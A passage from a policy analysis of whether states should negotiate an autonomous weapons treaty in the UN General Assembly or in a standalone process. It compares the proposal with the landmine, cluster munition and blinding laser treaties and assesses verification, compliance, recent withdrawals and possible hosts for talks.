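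The procedure clearly worked for the nuclear weapons treaty, which a determined majority got quickly over the opposition of the United States, Russia and most NATO members. That doesn't settle whether a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would do any good without the main military powers, and the answer may differ from the one for nuclear weapons.

Some of the 163 states that voted for the 2026 autonomous weapons resolution would probably abstain or vote against one that convened negotiations without a veto, as the 2016 resolution on the nuclear conference did. Only five states opposed the 2026 resolution, compared with 38 in 2016, but it sent the matter back to a forum where objectors have a veto. The sponsors have also done less groundwork in New York, where the Assembly has so far held only the two days of consultations, although the GGE's draft texts would give a new conference plenty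 to start from.

### Would a second forum weaken the CCW?

Russia has made the fullest case against moving the talks. In 2023, it told the First Committee that the GGE was "the only and best forum", because all the key states doing research on autonomous weapons take part and because it balances humanitarian concerns with legitimate defence interests. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) adds that the New York consultations had no "added value" and could make it harder for the GGE to narrow disagreements. The United States argued in 2023 that the CCW brings diplomats together with military, legal and technical experts, and that this had already produced agreed guiding principles.

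Duplication is a reasonable worry because small delegations cannot easily staff two sets of negotiations, and a government can use talks in one city as an excuse for refusing to compromise in the other. A conference would also need funding. In November 2025, the UN secretariat estimated that just three days of informal exchanges on military AI would cost about $78,000, and warned that they would depend on available cash.

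There is little evidence that the Assembly has damaged the GGE. The group agreed on its elements in September 2026, after three Assembly resolutions and the New York consultations, and the number of states ready to negotiate from its text rose over the same period. The resolutions may have helped by showing how few governments opposed progress, though nobody can separate their effect from that of the GGE's own meetings. This evidence covers only the Assembly's modest steps so far, and a rival treaty conference would be a bigger intrusion than two days of discussion.

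The objection that the Assembly lacks expertise is the weakest. Governments choose their own delegates, so they could send the same officers, lawyers and engineers to an Assembly conference as they send to the CCW. The Assembly can also meet outside New York, and in 2025 it decided to hold those exchanges on military AI in Geneva. But it cannot make Russia or the United States send anyone. If they stayed away, the negotiators would lose the expertise of armies that have some of the most advanced systems.

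Another objection is that two forums could produce two sets of rules. Russia complained in 2024 that the Assembly's resolution used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems" inconsistently, and that this could hamper the GGE's efforts to agree on a description. The GGE has since agreed on a description, which an Assembly conference could adopt, though it might prefer a wider definition.

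Landmine rules are already split between a CCW protocol, which restricts mines without banning them all, and a separate ban treaty. In the 2023 debate, India and Cuba both explained their abstentions on the landmine ban partly by pointing to the protocol. Defenders of the CCW can rightly say that its weaker rules bind some countries that would never have accepted a ban, and critics can rightly answer that the ban committed many other states to more without weakening those rules. The example suggests that overlapping treaties are untidy but workable.

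The main argument for the Assembly is that every UN member can take part. More than sixty members are outside the CCW, and they have as much reason as the parties to care how others use these weapons. Russia replied in 2024 that the GGE is already open to these states, although they attend as observers and have no part in its decisions. Russia also weakened its own argument that same month by demanding restrictions on observers at the CCW's annual meeting.

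Human Rights Watch also expects an Assembly process to give more weight to ethics, human rights, proliferation and the danger of an arms race. For Russia and India, the choice of forum is partly about what the treaty would cover. Russia objects because it thinks the resolutions overstate the risks and overlook the benefits, and India does not accept that human rights law belongs on the First Committee's agenda.

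UN sponsorship might also reassure governments that distrust treaties made by a self-selected group. In 2023, Egypt criticised the landmine and cluster munition treaties for being negotiated outside the UN. But it also abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty resolution, so UN sponsorship was not enough to win its support.

### Could supporters win the vote?

Supporters could probably win a vote to convene a conference. If all 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted as supporters in November voted in favor, opponents would need 50 votes to deny them a two-thirds majority. In the full Assembly, 35 states voted against the nuclear conference, including nearly all of NATO. Several European governments now support a treaty on autonomous weapons, although France and others that prize consensus might abstain.

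Supporters have so far chosen not to negotiate the treaty in the General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none", and the Assembly fits that description. Yet the sponsors of the 2024 draft resolution cut it to satisfy a small minority. That minority could not have blocked the resolution, so the sponsors must have preferred a broad vote to an ambitious text. The compromise won US support for one year.

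The sponsors had a good reason to wait for the Review Conference. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to adopt a treaty mandate there "would significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. The conference's compromise gives cautious governments a reason to wait again, until the GGE reports in 2028.

The First Committee's next regular session is in October 2027. If it convened a conference then, and negotiators matched the pace of 2016 and 2017, they could have a treaty by summer 2028. Supporters would therefore have to commit to the Assembly before they knew whether the GGE would recommend a binding protocol.

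## Would a standalone treaty work without the main military powers?

States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and nearly all the states that joined have complied. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty, and only weak evidence suggests that the bans have restrained them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, and breaches would be harder to detect.

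### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

In May 1996, the CCW's parties tightened their landmine rules, for instance by requiring that anti-personnel mines be detectable, but did not ban those mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to come back in December 1997 and sign a ban. Austria drafted the text, and states finished negotiating it in Oslo in under three weeks.

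Ten years later, Norway took the lead on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and then act like landmines. The CCW's November 2006 Review Conference agreed only to further discussion, and Norway announced its own talks as the meeting closed.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Canada, October 1996 | Norway, November 2006 |
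| Text adopted | Oslo, 18 September 1997 | Dublin, 30 May 2008 |
| Opened for signature | 3 December 1997 (122 signed) | 3 December 2008 (94 signed) |
| In force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals | Five | One |

Governments had to endorse a declaration supporting the aim of a landmine treaty to take full part in the final negotiations. Others could only observe. If consensus failed, the participants could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The United States came to Oslo in 1997 and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign, but it could not stop them from adopting the treaty.

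The United States did not take part in the 2008 Dublin negotiations on the cluster munitions treaty, but its allies negotiated with it in mind. Article 21 of the treaty lets members take part in joint operations with states that still use the weapon. Without that clause, some NATO members might not have joined.

CCW members tried again in 2011. The United States promoted a protocol that would have banned outright only cluster munitions made before 1980, and its supporters argued that it would cover the countries holding most of the world's stocks. About fifty states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, objected that it would legitimize weapons they had just banned. The proposal failed for lack of consensus, so this time the rule helped supporters of a stricter treaty, but the largest holders accepted no new limits. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since armies were most likely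 to scrap their oldest munitions anyway.

### What members gave up

The effect on members' arsenals is the easiest to measure. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, published by ICBL-CMC, the umbrella body of the campaigns against both weapons, reports that 94 members of the landmine treaty have destroyed a total of over 55 million mines. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026*, a German summary of the campaigners' latest annual survey, reports that 42 members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets.

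Compliance with the cluster munitions treaty has also been good. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008. Compliance with the landmine treaty has been weaker. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still hold mines. Thailand has accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies.

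The cluster munitions treaty bound at least two capable armies that had recently found the weapon useful, those of Britain and France, which belong to both treaties. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that the two countries and the United States dropped 61,000 cluster bombs on Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. Britain used the weapon in Iraq again in 2003. Some members might have scrapped their ageing weapons without a treaty, and many had never used them.

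Casualty figures are weaker evidence of the treaties' effect, because they depend heavily on which wars are being fought. Recorded casualties from mines and unexploded munitions more than halved between 1999 and 2013, then rose again. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the 2025 total at 6,929, up 10% in a year and the highest since 2020. Myanmar, which never joined the treaties, had the most casualties. In 2024, homemade mines of the kind that armed groups lay caused more casualties than factory-made ones, and a treaty between governments has little influence over those groups.

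Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which is a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention's members have stopped using the weapon, but that does not protect people from the armies of countries that never joined.

### Does stigma restrain states outside the treaties?

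Campaigners argue that a ban makes a weapon shameful, so that even countries outside the treaty become reluctant to use it. This would matter greatly for autonomous weapons, since the main producers would probably not join. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the campaigners' own publication, cites Israel and Cambodia, which have not joined the cluster munitions ban but protested when others allegedly used these weapons against them. This is weak evidence, because governments routinely complain about weapons fired at them, including kinds they own.

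The United States offers better examples. In 2014 and again in 2022, the US government limited its own use of anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political difficulty of getting exports approved. Saudi Arabia's use of the company's bombs in Yemen had caused an outcry by then, and the treaty banning cluster bombs probably helped turn that outcry against the weapon itself.

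These restraints did not last. The administration that restored the landmine limit in 2022 sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, apparently breaking a 1992 export moratorium. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. Three months later, the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Russia was the only other state to vote against it, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that have not joined the treaty.

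Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, also non-members, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and the campaigners found signs of new production in nine countries. Stigma may still have prevented some use, though nobody can count how much. But it was seldom enough to stop governments that were fighting a war or preparing for one.

### The withdrawals since 2025

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the landmine treaty over the winter of 2025–26. All five are close to Russia and cited the "security situation in our region", as ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports.

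Ukraine cannot leave the landmine treaty in the same way, because a state at war that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty does not allow this. The campaigners have since found that Ukraine has used mines, as Russia has done extensively since invading. They called other members' public reaction to the withdrawals and the suspension "relatively muted".

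Five countries have left the landmine treaty and Lebanon has joined, so membership has fallen only from a peak of 166 to 162. Norway, which borders Russia like the five that left, has stayed in. But the members that left were among those with the most reason to want mines, and they left when they thought they might need them. The same countries will probably be hard to recruit to an autonomous weapons treaty, given how much Ukraine's defence depends on drones.

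### Is autonomy too different from a landmine?

By the mid-1990s, surgeons and aid workers had documented thousands of landmine victims, and anyone could recognise the weapon that had injured them. It is much harder to show that an autonomous weapon has killed someone. Many systems in use help a human operator find targets, and Edwards (2026) points out in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that these differ from weapons that attack without further approval. The two can look identical from the outside, and a software update might allow a drone that needed an operator's consent to attack without it.

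Verification is a serious objection to an autonomous weapons treaty, mainly because violations would be hard to prove from physical evidence. Critics usually point to the lack of inspectors, but the landmine and cluster munitions treaties have no standing inspectorate either. Their members report on themselves, and only about half of the cluster munitions treaty's members file their annual updates regularly. These treaties work without inspectors because the weapons leave evidence. Investigators can photograph a bomblet and often identify its type and manufacturer, whereas the wreckage of a drone rarely shows who or what chose its target.

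A treaty could require members to test their weapons, keep records of each attack and review the software after changes. These rules would help a government that wanted to control its own forces and give its allies something to check, but they would do much less to expose a government that was cheating. Supporters can fairly reply that states accept many laws of war without inspections, including the rule against deliberately attacking civilians. That rule has clearly influenced well-disciplined armies, but others have broken it openly.

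The other difference is military value. Many armies saw anti-personnel mines as dispensable by 1997, whereas autonomy is becoming more useful. A drone that can choose its own target can keep operating when jamming cuts its link to the operator, and one soldier can launch many of them at once. In its working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States also repeated its argument that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians.

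Most supporters of a treaty, however, want to ban only some autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit those that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. An army could then keep, for example, a system that shoots down incoming missiles. Countries would give up less by joining such a treaty, but compliance would be even harder to verify, because whether a weapon is legal would depend partly on how soldiers used it. A total ban would be easier to monitor, but far fewer countries would accept one.

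### The precedent of blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers answers one part of this objection. States agreed to it before any army had used the weapon widely and without thousands of victims, although a Chinese company was already marketing one. Armies can still use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise prohibit a few uses of the technology and let armies keep the rest.

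The comparison with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers is limited, because armies gave up little then and restrictions on autonomy would affect many more weapons, from small drones to missiles and ships. In 1995 armies had other ways to disable an enemy soldier, and they kept the lasers they valued most. The precedent also supports the case for consensus, since the United States, Russia and China have all accepted the laser protocol. It is good evidence that states can ban a weapon early, but not that they should do so without the major powers.

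### Would it bind only the least dangerous states?

Critics say that a treaty without the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India would constrain only the armies that pose the least risk. A related complaint in the American paper is that binding rules would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified them. A member might also have to fight an enemy not bound by the treaty.

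Britain and France show that a treaty can matter without the largest powers if other capable armies join. But a treaty supported mainly by states with no plans to acquire autonomous weapons would change little at first, though it could still discourage those states from buying the weapons once they become cheap.

Supporters also hope to reach non-members through trade. The cluster munitions treaty forbids members to transfer the weapon or to help others do what it bans. In August 2026, the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, some of them in Bulgaria, which is a member of the treaty. If Bulgaria stops its companies from taking part, it will show that a treaty can obstruct the trade of states outside it.

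A similar ban would have less effect on autonomous weapons. A government can refuse to export a finished weapon, but the cameras, processors and software inside it also have civilian uses, and the largest producers can make most of what they need or buy it elsewhere. The treaty would affect smaller importers more if several exporting countries joined, because these importers often depend on foreign suppliers for complete systems.

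A treaty could also influence the United States through its alliances. If several NATO members could not lawfully assist an autonomous attack, American commanders planning a joint operation would have to work around them or change the plan. Governments would probably insist on an exemption like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions to avoid this problem. A stricter rule on assistance would put more pressure on Washington, but fewer of its allies would join.

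The evidence is weakest for the hope that the major powers will join later. Both treaties have grown, and their most recent members include Lebanon and Tonga for landmines and Vanuatu for cluster munitions. But none of the five powers has joined either, 29 years after the landmine treaty opened for signature and 18 years after the cluster munitions treaty did. The United States has moved towards the landmine ban and away from it again.

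The critics are therefore largely right about the five powers. Their conclusion that a treaty would be pointless is less persuasive, because autonomous weapons will spread beyond those five arsenals, and a treaty could reduce the number of other governments that buy, sell and use them. The value of that reduction depends on whether countries with serious armies and arms industries sign, and the withdrawals suggest that European governments are warier of such commitments than they were in 1997.

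### Who would convene the talks?

The calls for a new process come mainly from outside government. Two days before the Review Conference opened, Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, doubted that Russia and the United States would accept any legal limits in the CCW. According to Løvold, who writes for Lex International, the "parallel process" she proposed would draw on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. On 21 November, after the conference had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to seek rules "elsewhere". Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on the risks of AI, had urged states to work "both within and beyond" the CCW.

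Governments have been more patient. According to Automated Decision Research, the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 specified talks "within the CCW". Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that committed states were increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW. But he expected that whether a process like Oslo began would depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to act if it achieves too little.

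Press coverage in the two weeks after the conference mentions no government that has offered to host talks. Norway made its offer on cluster munitions on the last day of the 2006 conference, which suggests that no government was ready to do the same this time. One may still come forward, since Canada took about five months to issue its invitation in 1996. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand would be natural candidates. All four helped Norway run the cluster munitions talks and were among the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation in the CCW this October.

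Waiting for the GGE's report before starting separate talks would delay a treaty by years. The landmine treaty took eleven months from invitation to adoption, and the cluster munitions treaty took eighteen. If a government invited states to negotiate when the CCW's parties receive the report in late 2028, and the talks went as quickly, states would adopt a treaty between late 2029 and the middle of 2030.
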